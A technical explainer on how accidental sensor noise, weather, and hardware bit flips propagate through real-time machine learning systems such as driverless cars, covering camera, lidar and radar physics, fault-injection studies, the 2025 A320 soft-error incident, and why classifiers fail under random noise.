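# Accidental noise in real-time machine learning systems and the risk of catastrophic errors

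## What accidental perturbations are and how a real-time system acts on its inputs

Accidental noise in a real-time machine learning system is unintended disturbance of the data the system acts on. A real-time system must deliver each output before a deadline set by the physical world. For example, a driverless car has to brake before it reaches an obstacle, and a plant controller has to close a valve before a tank overflows. In these systems, a model fitted to many examples turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings or directly into a command. The data always contain errors, including speckle in dim camera images and errors from sources such as fog, glare, electrical spikes and flipped memory bits. Nearly all of these errors have no consequences, but a few lead to serious harm, and most of the difficulty lies in identifying the harmful ones.

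### Perturbations, attacks and plain mistakes

An accidental perturbation is an unintended change to a system's input or internal data that is not part of what the system is meant to measure. Raindrops on a lens and voltage spikes in a pressure gauge both cause them. An adversarial perturbation is a change someone makes deliberately to cause an error, such as putting a sticker on a stop sign so that a classifier misreads it.

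Engineers and lawyers both distinguish accidental perturbations from deliberate ones. In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2019) treat deliberate manipulation as a security concern and exclude it from their account of safety. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) find a similar division in Article 15 of the Act, which covers unintentional causes under robustness and intentional ones under cybersecurity.

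Intent also affects how likely a given change is. An attacker looks for the rare change that defeats the model, whereas fog and electrical interference occur regardless of the model's weak points. A score for resistance to attack may therefore be a poor guide to performance in bad weather. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) argues that adversarial robustness is not necessarily a valid measure of robustness to noise, measurement errors or drift. The two subjects do overlap, however. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, describes adversarial examples as symptoms of model weaknesses that matter even without an attacker.

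The literature does not use these terms consistently. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey et al., 2023) calls laser pulses that bounce off metal surfaces "adversarial noise" because the resulting errors are abrupt and hard to model. Nobody aims the pulses at the car, so they are accidental under the definitions above.

Perturbations are distinct from two other causes of error, distribution shift and a model's lack of skill. Suppose a car fails to brake for a cyclist. If fog has hidden the cyclist in the image, the input is perturbed. If the cyclist rides a new kind of cargo bike that never appeared in the training data, the image is accurate but the world has changed, which researchers call distribution shift or domain shift. If the bicycle is ordinary and the image is clean, the model lacks skill. A rough test for a perturbation is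 to substitute a clean reading and see whether the error disappears. The test is rough because causes can combine. A model trained in a sunny region may fail in fog that a better-trained model would have handled, and the error would disappear with a clean image even though a gap in the training data contributed to it.

"Noise" has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it is the random variation in a sensor's readings when it repeatedly measures the same unchanging thing. In the broad sense, it is anything that spoils the input, including glare, fog and dirt. The phrase "accidental noise" normally has the broad sense, and the survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) also leans towards it when it refers to the "natural noise" behind image corruptions. Glare, fog, dirt and drift are better called sensor degradation because they last, and "noise" on its own has the narrow sense below.

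No system can withstand every disturbance, so a claim of robustness has to specify which disturbances it covers. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), an analysis of the EU rules, rejects instructions such as "robust to dissimilar inputs" as too vague to assess. The *Guideline* also distinguishes disturbances that the application should handle correctly, perhaps light drizzle, from inputs that allow no meaningful output, such as an image from a lens covered in mud. In the second case, the system should detect the problem.

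### From sensor to actuator

If a car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and its cameras deliver ten readings a second, it moves 3 m between readings.

The chain starts with the sensor, which converts light, laser echoes or radar echoes into numbers. A perception model, usually a neural network, converts the numbers into a list of objects, for instance a pedestrian 80 m ahead. Tracking links the detections from successive readings to estimate where each object is and where it is going. Planning then computes a path and a speed, and converts these into commands for the throttle, brake and steering. The actuators, such as the brakes and the steering motor, carry out the commands. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes two industrial driving systems with this general structure, from NVIDIA and Baidu. Both also have a controller between planning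 and the actuators that smooths the commands to prevent sudden changes.

If glare erases the pedestrian from a single image, perception detects no pedestrian in that image. Tracking still predicts the pedestrian's position from the previous reading, so the planner continues to brake and the lost reading does not affect braking. The outcome may be quite different if the glare lasts for a full second, because ten readings in a row show an empty road, a typical tracker drops an object that it has not matched for that long, and the car travels 30 m in that time.

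The chain is also a closed loop, meaning that the system's actions change what its sensors read next. Waite and colleagues write the loop as three equations, given here in simplified notation:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

y(k) = g(x(k))

u(k) = h(y(k))

Here x is the true state of the car (its position and speed, for example), y is the measurement, u is the command, and k counts the time steps. The function f describes the physics, g the sensor together with its noise, and h the perception and control software. An error in y(k) changes the command u(k), which changes the state x(k+1) and therefore the next measurement. A test on stored photographs does not capture this feedback, because the next photograph is the same whatever the model outputs.

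Waite and colleagues give an example from earlier experiments with a one-tenth-scale racing car. Researchers had trained its controllers in simulation and verified mathematically that they were safe there, but the car crashed repeatedly on a real track. Reflective surfaces had deflected some of the laser pulses, so the scan showed gaps where there were walls. When the researchers covered the surfaces, the number of crashes fell significantly. This is good evidence that the reflections caused many of the crashes, though driving a small car on an indoor track is very different from driving on a motorway.

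### What real time adds

The first addition is the deadline. The most important delay is the end-to-end latency, the total time from sensor input to actuator output. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) points out that this total needs its own limit even when every component meets its own deadline. The component delays add up. If perception, tracking, planning and the final command each take just under 100 ms, each is on time for a system that runs ten cycles per second, but the brakes respond to a scene that is nearly 400 ms old, and the example car has moved about 12 m in that time.

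Measurements on real vehicles confirm that a model's speed alone is a poor guide to whether plans arrive on time. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a driving model on a vehicle limited to 5.4 km/h, with a deadline of 1.2 s. The model's median computing time met the deadline while the vehicle was parked. On the test loop, with the whole chain running, new plans arrived too late in a fifth of the control steps. *DrivingBench* (2026) had general-purpose vision-language models drive a Toyota Corolla that kept rolling while they computed. The fastest model, Astra, took a median of 4.9 s to issue a motion command, and the slowest, Fable, took 22.2 s. With Astra, the car had typically moved about 4 m since the camera took the last image the model had received. General-purpose models are far too slow for the example car.

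How much delay a driving system tolerates is less clear. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports collision rates of 0 to 25% with up to 100 ms of added delay, and 83 to 100% at 200 ms. In *SWIFT* (2026), another simulation study, the driving score fell more gradually, from 75.6 at 100 ms to 50.2 at 500 ms and 11.3 at 1,000 ms. The *SWIFT* test also lowered the number of decisions per second as the delay grew, so it does not isolate the effect of old information. The results probably differ because of different routes, speeds and controllers, and neither should be applied to another vehicle.

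A real-time system also cannot measure the same scene again. A radiologist with a blurred scan can order another one of the same patient, but by the time the example car takes another reading, it is 3 m closer and the scene has changed. The car can also draw on stored information such as maps, which are unaffected by glare but do not show pedestrians. In *Clarification of "real-time" as used in definitions of tactical and operational functions* (2026), OICA and CLEPA, the trade associations of car makers and suppliers, propose changing UN rules to make clear that real-time sensing may combine live sensor input with maps.

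Finally, no human checks the command before the car carries it out. UN rules require the driver to supervise a driver-assistance system. Only automated driving systems, levels 3 to 5 on the SAE scale of driving automation, may let the driver disengage from driving. Even a supervising driver can only correct an action that has already begun. *TURBO* (2025) puts human reaction times at 390 ms to 1.2 s, during which the example car travels 12 to 36 m.

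### Missed detections, false alarms and correlation

A system can fail to react to something that is there (a missed detection) or react to something that is not (a false alarm), for example by braking hard for a shadow when a lorry is close behind. Both errors can injure people, and reducing one tends to increase the other.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of missing and phantom vehicles in 18,356 simulated runs. A car had to cross a one-way street on which five other vehicles had right of way, while errors were injected into the object list that passed from perception to control. In undisturbed runs, roughly one crossing in a hundred ended in a collision. Deleting a real vehicle raised the odds of a collision to 5.2 times those of the undisturbed runs, and adding a phantom vehicle raised them to 2.2 times.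 When the error concerned the third vehicle in the row, however, the odds fell to about a quarter of the baseline, perhaps because an error can by chance make the car wait.

Noise is independent when its value at one moment does not help to predict its value at the next, and correlated when it does. (Noise can also be correlated across sensors, as when low sun dazzles two cameras together.) If the example car misses a pedestrian in 1% of readings and the misses are independent, the probability of three misses in a row is one in a million. If each miss makes the next one 90% likely, as persistent glare might, the probability is about one in 120. In the same experiment, Nascimento and colleagues injected both intermittent and permanent errors. For intermittent errors, the software made a new random draw every cycle of about 14.5 ms. For permanent errors, it drew once and kept any error for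 the whole run. At a given probability setting, both forms corrupt the same share of driving time on average, but bunching the errors together was more dangerous, with collision odds 3.9 times the baseline for permanent errors and 2.3 times for intermittent ones.

The closest distance to another vehicle shrank by about 1.6 m even when the probability setting was 1%, nearly as much as at 50%. Most runs at 1% in the permanent form contained no injected error, so the errors can hardly explain the decrease. The disturbed and undisturbed batches probably differed in some other way, which makes comparisons among the disturbed runs more reliable than comparisons with the baseline. Among the disturbed runs, the odds of a collision relative to the baseline rose from 0.64 at the 1% setting to 8.5 at 50%.

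### When an error becomes catastrophic

Eclipse reproduces the definition of a hazard from the *STPA Handbook*, a manual of hazard analysis. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in the surroundings. This covers more than broken parts. A camera facing the low sun may leave a car in a hazardous state even though the camera is working exactly as it was built to.

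Jha and colleagues express the danger for a moving car as a margin, which is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop. If the example car brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 75 m to stop, so a pedestrian 80 m ahead leaves a margin of 5 m. Ignoring computing delay, one lost reading uses up 3 m of that margin, and the car still stops in time. With two lost readings it hits the pedestrian at about 12 km/h, and with ten it hits at about 62 km/h.

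A safe state is a condition the system can enter to avoid harm, such as a shut valve or a parked car. The example car is 75 m and five seconds away from its safe state.

An error is catastrophic when the harm is severe, too little time remains to recover, and no other layer of the system catches the mistake. These conditions rarely coincide. Jha and colleagues made 5,000 random fault injections into the two driving systems in simulation, and none caused a safety hazard. They then used a statistical model of the car to search for the worst combinations of fault and moment, and found 561 faults. Of these, 460 created hazards, all in just 68 of 7,200 scenes. In one example at 33.5 m/s, another car changed lanes and cut the margin from 20 m to 2 m. A false throttle command at that moment caused a crash that braking could no longer prevent. These results somewhat overstate the contrast between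 random and selected faults, because the search used extreme values for the corrupted outputs while many of the random faults were single flipped bits.

The researchers give three reasons why random faults faded. The systems recalculated everything 60 to 100 times a second, which gave a brief error little time to affect the brakes, filters and smoothing damped what remained, and most scenes left some safety margin. The first two protections work well against a flipped bit, which the next calculation overwrites, but much less well against glare or fog, which spoil the next reading too. A filter that receives the same wrong value for long enough will eventually output it. The risk of catastrophe therefore depends heavily on how often a lasting disturbance coincides with a scene that has little safety margin.

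## Where noise arises in sensors and processors

How many readings a disturbance affects depends mostly on its physical cause. Photons arrive at random, so the error they cause is different in every image, whereas mud on the lens causes the same error until someone wipes it off.

### Photon counting in cameras

A camera's lens focuses light onto a silicon chip with millions of tiny receivers. Each receiver turns photons (particles of light) into electrons, and a circuit converts their charge into a number that measures brightness and becomes one pixel (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2022, *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications*).

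Photons arrive at random moments, even from a perfectly steady lamp. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the actual count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the typical deviation is √N. This is photon noise, also called shot noise. The electronics add read noise, whose typical size r (in electrons) does not depend on the light. Independent errors add as squares, so the total noise is √(N + r²). If each photon yields one electron, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the size of the measured quantity divided by the typical size of the noise, is:

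SNR = N / √(N + r²)

Yang, Kang and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *Towards Spatially-Varying Gain and Binning* and split r² into noise from before and after the amplifier.

Suppose r is 5 electrons. At 10,000 photons, the noise is about 100 and the SNR is 99.9, so the pixel's brightness fluctuates by about 1%. At 100 photons, the noise is 11.2 and the SNR is 8.9, so the brightness fluctuates by about 11%. An evenly lit dark coat then looks speckled, and the speckles change from one image to the next.

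Two pixels, one on the coat and one on a road surface 20% brighter, illustrate the effect on detection. In good light they receive 10,000 and 12,000 photons, and the difference of 2,000 is 13 times its noise. At night they might receive 100 and 120. The difference of 20 barely exceeds its noise of 16, so a single pair of pixels cannot reliably distinguish the coat from the road.

Better electronics help only a little here. Even a perfect sensor with no read noise has an SNR of 10 at 100 photons. *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026) describes photon noise as a fundamental limit for ordinary light, unlike read noise, which engineers can reduce. The remedy is to collect more light. According to University of Sheffield notes on astronomical cameras, doubling the exposure time raises the SNR by a factor of 1.4 when photon noise dominates and by a factor of 2 when read noise dominates. Astronomers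 can keep the shutter open for minutes, but a car at 30 m/s moves 60 cm during a 20 ms exposure, which smears nearby objects across the image.

Merging neighbouring pixels also collects more light. Yang and colleagues show that averaging n pixels raises the SNR by a factor of √n when photon noise dominates, but loses detail. In a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view, a pedestrian half a metre wide at 80 m covers about 11 pixels from side to side. Merging four-by-four blocks quadruples the SNR but leaves fewer than three pixels across the pedestrian.

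*Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) also describes two smaller components of the noise in a pixel. Quantization noise is the rounding error from turning a continuous voltage into a whole number. Banding is an error that a whole row or column of pixels shares, so it appears as stripes. Ceccarelli and Secci find these stripes most visible in dark colours. Averaging along a striped row does not remove the stripe, because every pixel in the row has the same error.

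### Glare and fog

Each receiver can hold a limited amount of charge. Once it is full, or saturated, further photons add nothing and the pixel stays at its maximum value, which is 255 on the common 8-bit scale. Unlike photon noise, which makes the measured brightness uncertain, saturation leaves no record of how far the light exceeded the limit.

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) simulates glare by adding a round patch of light to a photograph and capping pixel values at 255. At the centre, the patch adds between 1.0 and 1.5 times 255, so every pixel there turns white whatever the scene contains. The added light fades outward along a bell curve, but at a distance of one radius (150 to 300 pixels), the weakest setting still adds about 155. A coat with a value of 60 then becomes 215, while a road with a value of 120 would become 275 but is capped at 255.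 The difference between them shrinks from 60 to 40.

*Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal* (2025) shows that stray light in the lens, known as veiling glare, lowers contrast across the whole image, not just in a patch, and shifts its colours. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of how emergency lights affect driver-assistance cameras, notes that a bright source just outside the frame can also cause lens flare, and that microscopic scratches from everyday use contribute to flare. A camera may therefore become more prone to glare as it ages.

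Fog removes contrast gradually. The standard model gives the brightness I of a pixel as:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

Here J is the brightness the object would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and t is the share of the object's light that gets through. This share falls as the distance d or the fog density β increases. If β is 0.03 per metre, which limits visibility to roughly 100 m, and A is 200, then t is 0.55 at 20 m, and the difference in brightness between the coat and the road shrinks from 60 to 33. At 80 m, t is 0.09, and the coat has a pixel value of 187 and the road 193, both close to the brightness of the fog.

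Software can in principle restore the contrast by solving the formula for J, but this requires dividing by t, which at 80 m also multiplies the noise by 11. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research that found that sensor noise, as well as lost contrast, limits what a camera can resolve in fog.

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* simulates fog more simply, by blending each photograph towards a patchy white haze with an opacity of 40 to 80%. The opacity doesn't depend on distance, so a cyclist at 10 m can fade as much as a lorry at 100 m. Real fog hides distant objects first, and a fast car has to detect those objects in order to stop. A test with this kind of haze may therefore misjudge the danger at speed.

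Ceccarelli and Secci also list dirt, sand, ice, condensation, dead pixels and a blurred or broken lens. For each failure, they record whether the camera delivers no image or an altered one. Most of the failures they list can produce an altered image, which software may mistake for a valid one, whereas it can easily detect a missing image. They could not rank the failures by risk because they found no reference data for credible ratings.

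### Lidar and radar

Lidar measures distance with short laser pulses. A pulse that comes back after time T has covered the distance twice, so the object is cT/2 away, where c is the speed of light. The echo from a pedestrian at 80 m takes 533 nanoseconds. If the pulse hits a snowflake 5 m away, an echo comes back after 33 nanoseconds and the scan contains a point where there is no obstacle. Rain and snow add scattered points like this, mostly close to the sensor and in different places in each scan. Dust and spray can be harder to deal with, because a dense cloud returns many neighbouring points that resemble a solid object, sometimes for seconds.

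Other conditions remove points from the scan. Fog weakens the pulse on the way out and on the way back, so a fraction e^(−2βd) survives. If the fog in the camera example weakens laser light as much as visible light, less than 1% is left at 80 m. Mirror-like surfaces deflect the pulse away from the sensor, as happened to the small racing car that Waite and colleagues describe, and matt black surfaces absorb most of it. All of these leave a gap in the scan, but so does open air, so the scan alone does not show whether the way is clear.

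Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog with little loss. Its main weakness is clutter, the unwanted echoes from objects such as guard rails, manhole covers and sign gantries. A manhole cover may return a stronger echo than a pedestrian, and it appears in the reading as a stationary object in the lane.

A multipath ghost is an object that appears in the wrong place because the wave bounced off something on the way. Suppose another car is 40 m ahead and a metal barrier runs along the road 3 m to the side. A wave that bounces off the barrier on the way out and back gives the same reading as a second car 6 m to the side, at a distance of 40.4 m. The ghost keeps pace with the real car, has a believable speed, and can last as long as the barrier continues.

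Radar interference comes from other transmitters, increasingly the radars of other cars. It usually raises the background noise, which hides weak echoes. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so a tenfold rise in noise cuts the detection range by a factor of about 1.8. A radar that can detect a pedestrian up to 80 m away would then detect one only within 45 m, too late for the example car, which needs 75 m to stop.

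Engineers test each type of sensor separately because the symptoms of noise differ so much between them. TechWorks' *Report on noise factor analysis* (2026), for instance, reviews test methods for cameras, lidar and radar in turn and analyses data from winter trials. The causes overlap more than the symptoms, and *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* takes a framework first built for lidar and applies it to cameras.

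### Plant sensors

A sensor in a chemical plant usually delivers a single number, such as a temperature or a tank level. There is no surrounding data to make an error stand out, so a fault shows in how the number changes over time. Four patterns are common. The examples below assume a tank whose contents are at 80 °C.

Drift is a slow departure from the true value as the sensor ages or fouls. At 0.1 °C a week, the reading is about 5 °C off after a year, but the change between successive readings is too small to look suspicious. A spike is a brief jump, perhaps to 310 °C for one reading when a large motor starts nearby. A stuck value stays at 80.0 °C while the tank heats up. A working sensor almost always fluctuates a little, so a perfectly constant reading suggests a fault. A dropout is a reading that fails to arrive. Many plants send readings as a current between 4 and 20 mA so that a broken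 wire, which gives 0 mA, can't be mistaken for a low temperature. Some control software fills a dropout with the last valid reading, which makes a long dropout look exactly like a stuck value.

### Flipped bits in memory and logic

A correct sensor reading can still change inside the computer. Cosmic rays produce fast particles in the atmosphere, and a particle that strikes a chip can leave enough charge to flip a stored bit. Engineers call this single-event upset a soft error because the chip is undamaged and works normally once the program writes a new value. Low supply voltage can also cause soft errors.

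The damage depends on which bit flips. Neural networks commonly store their weights, the numbers they learn in training, in a 32-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the mantissa. Apart from the sign, the stored number is:

1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − 127)

The most extreme errors in a 32-bit floating-point weight come from flips in a single bit, the first bit of the exponent. If that bit flips in a weight of 0.5, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10^38. If the first bit of the mantissa flips instead, the weight becomes 0.75, and if the last bit of the mantissa flips, the weight changes by 0.00000006, which has no practical effect. The first exponent bit is 0 for any weight between −2 and 2, which covers nearly all weights in a typical network, and flipping it multiplies the weight by 2^128. Flips in the other exponent bits of a small weight mostly shrink it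 towards zero, because most of those bits are already 1.

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits. The usual kind repairs one flipped bit in a word and detects two, but may miss three. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, points out that error-correcting memory does not protect the processor's own registers and cache. Airliners therefore rely mainly on redundancy, such as three channels that perform the same calculation and vote on the result. Daniels and fellow developers also added protection in the software for the Airbus A380's landing gear, keeping three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted, so that the program could detect and restore a corrupted copy.

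### Faults injected into two driving agents

In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues measured how flipped bits affect two driving agents in the CARLA simulator. Learning by Cheating is a research agent that drives without human help. Its network takes a camera image, the speed and a command such as "turn left", and outputs five points for the car to steer through. OpenPilot is a driver-assistance system that supports more than 250 car models and hands control back to the driver when its safety checks find a problem.

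Learning by Cheating has about 21 million weights and 680 million bits that could flip, far too many to test one by one. The researchers flipped two bits in a single weight, saved the corrupted network and tested it driving on a curved road in cloudy weather. They chose 1,000 fault locations at random in one set of experiments, the 500 most important weights in another, and the 50 most important in a third. They measured importance as (g·w)², where w is the weight and g is the gradient, which indicates how strongly the network's error responds to a small change in that weight.

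A hazard was counted when the car left its lane by more than a set margin at speed or, in the OpenPilot runs, followed another car too closely. The Learning by Cheating runs had no car in front.

| Faulty weight | Learning by Cheating: hazards | Learning by Cheating: accidents | OpenPilot: hazards | OpenPilot: accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 5.9% | 5.9% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
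| Among the top 500 | 12% | 12% | 10.8% | at most 0.3% |
| Among the top 50 | 14% | 14% | 22.7% | at most 0.5% |

With Learning by Cheating, every hazard ended in an accident, and the hazards appeared within one to two seconds. In one run, only one of the five steering points was wrong, but the car took the corner too wide and hit a wall. OpenPilot had far fewer accidents because it returned control to the driver in about a fifth of the runs. Its low accident figures therefore depend on a driver who takes over in time.

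The position of the flipped bits mattered more than their number. For Learning by Cheating, single flips in the exponent caused the most hazards, ahead of triple and double flips, and single flips in the mantissa caused the fewest. This is expected from the number format, because a double flip at random positions often misses the exponent.

A random fault caused an accident in about one in seventeen runs of Learning by Cheating, whereas none of the 5,000 random faults that Jha and colleagues injected into two industrial systems created a hazard. The main reason is probably that the faults in Learning by Cheating lasted longer. Schmedding and colleagues corrupted the network before each run and left it corrupted, so every image passed through the same bad weight, although they call these faults transient. Many of the faults that Jha and colleagues injected lasted for a single calculation.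 Learning by Cheating also lacks alerts and safety checks.

The percentages in both results apply only when a fault has occurred and the system keeps driving with it, so neither result gives an accident rate for real cars. Error-correcting memory would have detected a double flip, and a well-designed system could then reload the weights or stop. Schmedding and colleagues state that transient faults have already contributed to crashes, but they cite only a 2013 news article about a case involving Toyota.

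The same study also tested a low-overhead repair called Ranger, which limits values inside the network to the range observed in fault-free driving. For two corrupted networks with the fault in an early or middle layer, it reduced the accident rate from 100% to zero. It hardly helped two others with the fault near the output. One still crashed in every run, and the other's accident rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.4%. A wrong value close to the output reaches the steering almost directly, and the upper limit of the normal range can still be a very bad command.

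### The Airbus A320 case

The most prominent recent case of a suspected soft error comes from aviation and did not involve machine learning. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, suddenly pitched nose-down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records. The crew diverted to Tampa. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a preliminary notice by the French accident investigators, BEA, reports that the event lasted four to five seconds and coincided with a likely switchover between elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

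On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that its analysis of the event showed that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". In *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), Airbus traced the weakness to one type of ELAC running software version L104 and told airlines to go back to the previous version before the next flight. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported for Bloomberg that about 6,000 jets might need the fix. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, made the change mandatory the same day. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) keeps that requirement and describes the worst case as an uncommanded elevator movement that could load the aircraft's structure beyond its strength.

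The evidence for a particle strike is indirect. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian space-weather centre, reports that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator coupled to real aircraft computers and ruled out everything except radiation. The Sun is a doubtful source, however. Radiation specialists quoted in University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) found it "somewhat puzzling" that Airbus referred to intense solar radiation, because radiation at that altitude was normal that day. SIDC considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more plausible. EASA's directive of July 2026 does not mention radiation and calls a computer malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026.

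If a particle did cause the dive, ordinary background radiation was enough to flip the bit, and the software determined whether the flipped bit could affect the elevator. Earlier software versions on the same type of computer did not have this weakness. Daniels guesses that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check.

A real solar storm followed on 11 November and raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level. SIDC cites an estimate of around 60 memory errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak. The weights of Learning by Cheating take up about 85 megabytes, so at that rate about five bits would have flipped per hour in a copy at that altitude, before any error correction. The rate on the ground is far lower because the atmosphere absorbs most of the particles.

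### Which sources average out

The simplest defence against noise is to average several readings. If each reading has a variance of σ² and any two readings have a correlation of ρ, the average of n readings has the variance:

σ²·[1/n + (1 − 1/n)·ρ]

Averaging ten readings with independent noise (ρ = 0) reduces the typical error to 32% of its original size. With ρ = 0.5, averaging ten readings reduces it only to 74%, and no number of readings brings it below 71%. Averaging does not reduce a constant error, such as a fixed offset.

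| Where the error arises | Mostly averages out | Does not average out |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Photon noise, read noise | Steady glare, fog, dirt, fixed stripes |
| Lidar | Scattered points from rain and snow | Dust clouds, gaps at mirror-like surfaces, fog |
| Radar | Random receiver noise, short bursts of interference | Clutter, ghosts along a barrier, constant interference |
| Plant sensor | Random variation, isolated spikes | Drift, stuck values, long dropouts |
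| Processor | A flipped bit in a value that the next calculation replaces | A flipped bit in a stored weight |

Spikes fit the middle column less well than the other entries do. One reading of 310 °C among nine of 80 °C raises the average to 103 °C, which could be enough to trigger an alarm. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, stays at 80 °C.

The time scale of the noise also affects how much averaging helps. Low sun behind a row of trees flickers several times a second, so averaging over a second removes part of the glare. Over an open field, the same sun causes constant glare until the road bends. Averaging also takes time, and the example car needs almost a second to collect ten readings.

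## How random noise changes a neural network's output, and what training does about it

Averaging never removes all the noise, so some always reaches the neural network. It may change the network's answer completely or not at all, depending largely on how close the clean input is to an input that the network gets wrong. Most research on this uses classifiers that name the object in a small photograph. This task is much simpler than driving, but it allows exact measurements, and the same geometry applies to larger inputs.

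### The error set and the decision boundary

A digital image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as "frog" and "ship". Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. An image is therefore a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, and noise moves the point. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.1 is about 25 levels on the 8-bit scale.

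A classifier divides this space into regions, one for each answer, and the surface between two regions is a decision boundary. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines a classifier's error set as all the points it gets wrong. Suppose the classifier recognises a clean photograph of a frog, and the noise is too weak to hide the frog from a person. Near this photograph, the error set is then everything on the far side of the decision boundary, and noise causes an error when it moves the photograph's point across that boundary.

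Two quantities describe how safe the photograph is. The error rate μ is the share of noisy copies that land in the error set. The distance d from the clean photograph to the nearest point in the error set is the size of the smallest change that causes an error. An attacker looks for this smallest change.

### From the error rate to the nearest error

For a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat, μ determines d exactly. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it adds to each of the n pixel values an independent random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Movement parallel to the boundary has no effect, so only the movement towards it matters. Gaussian noise of this kind has the same spread in every direction, so the movement towards the boundary also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. An error occurs when this movement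 exceeds d:

μ = P(σZ > d) = Φ(−d/σ)

Here Z is a standard normal variable and Φ(t) is the probability that Z is below t. Solving for d gives:

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

The minus sign makes d positive, because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative whenever the error rate is below one half.

Ford and colleagues work through an example with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error lies at a distance of 0.23. The noise is much longer, with a typical length of σ√n, or 5.54 in 3,072 dimensions. So a classifier that handles 99% of random changes of length 5.54 fails on a change 24 times smaller that points straight at the boundary. Random noise does so little harm for its size because nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary.

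By the same formula, the error rate rises sharply with the amount of noise, so a modest loss of light can make a very rare error common. If d stays at 0.23 and σ doubles to 0.2, the error rate rises from 1% to 12%. If σ halves to 0.05, the error rate falls to about two in a million.

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the image in many small steps, each chosen to make the network's answer worse. They did this for several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and most images lay close to the line that the formula predicts. The network that deviated most had undergone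 adversarial training, described below, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

Individual images can deviate much more. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to copies of one panda photograph, the network labeled 0.1% of them "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error, and the search found one at 0.189. However, a search for any wrong answer found one at 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance. Evidently, a region of errors can be very close to an image but too small for random noise to hit often.

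For any classifier with an error rate in noise of μ (below one half), the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat decision boundary is the best case. A camera at night delivers only noisy images, so with the numbers above, at least half of them would be within 0.23 of an error even without any further disturbance.

### How much larger random noise has to be

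*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) examines how far an image has to move in a random direction before the classifier's answer changes. If the decision boundary is nearly flat, this distance is about √n times the distance to the nearest error, where n is the number of dimensions (d in the paper). This is because only about 1/√n of a random step's length points towards the boundary.

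For CIFAR-10 images, √n is 55. The factor of 24 above is smaller because it corresponds to a lower error rate. Noise 24 times as long as the smallest harmful change causes errors in 1% of cases, and noise 55 times as long causes them in 16%. For the study's ImageNet networks, whose inputs have about 150,000 dimensions, √n is close to 400.

The protection shrinks if the noise is partly aimed. Suppose a perturbation is limited to m randomly drawn directions but is the worst possible one within them. The component of the shortest route to the boundary that lies in these directions is about √(m/n) times the route's full length, so the perturbation has to be about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest one that causes an error. If m is 1% of n, this factor is 10, whatever the size of the image. Fawzi and colleagues tested this on four networks with 1,000 images each. For values of m from 1% of n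 up to n, the measured distances were on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones.

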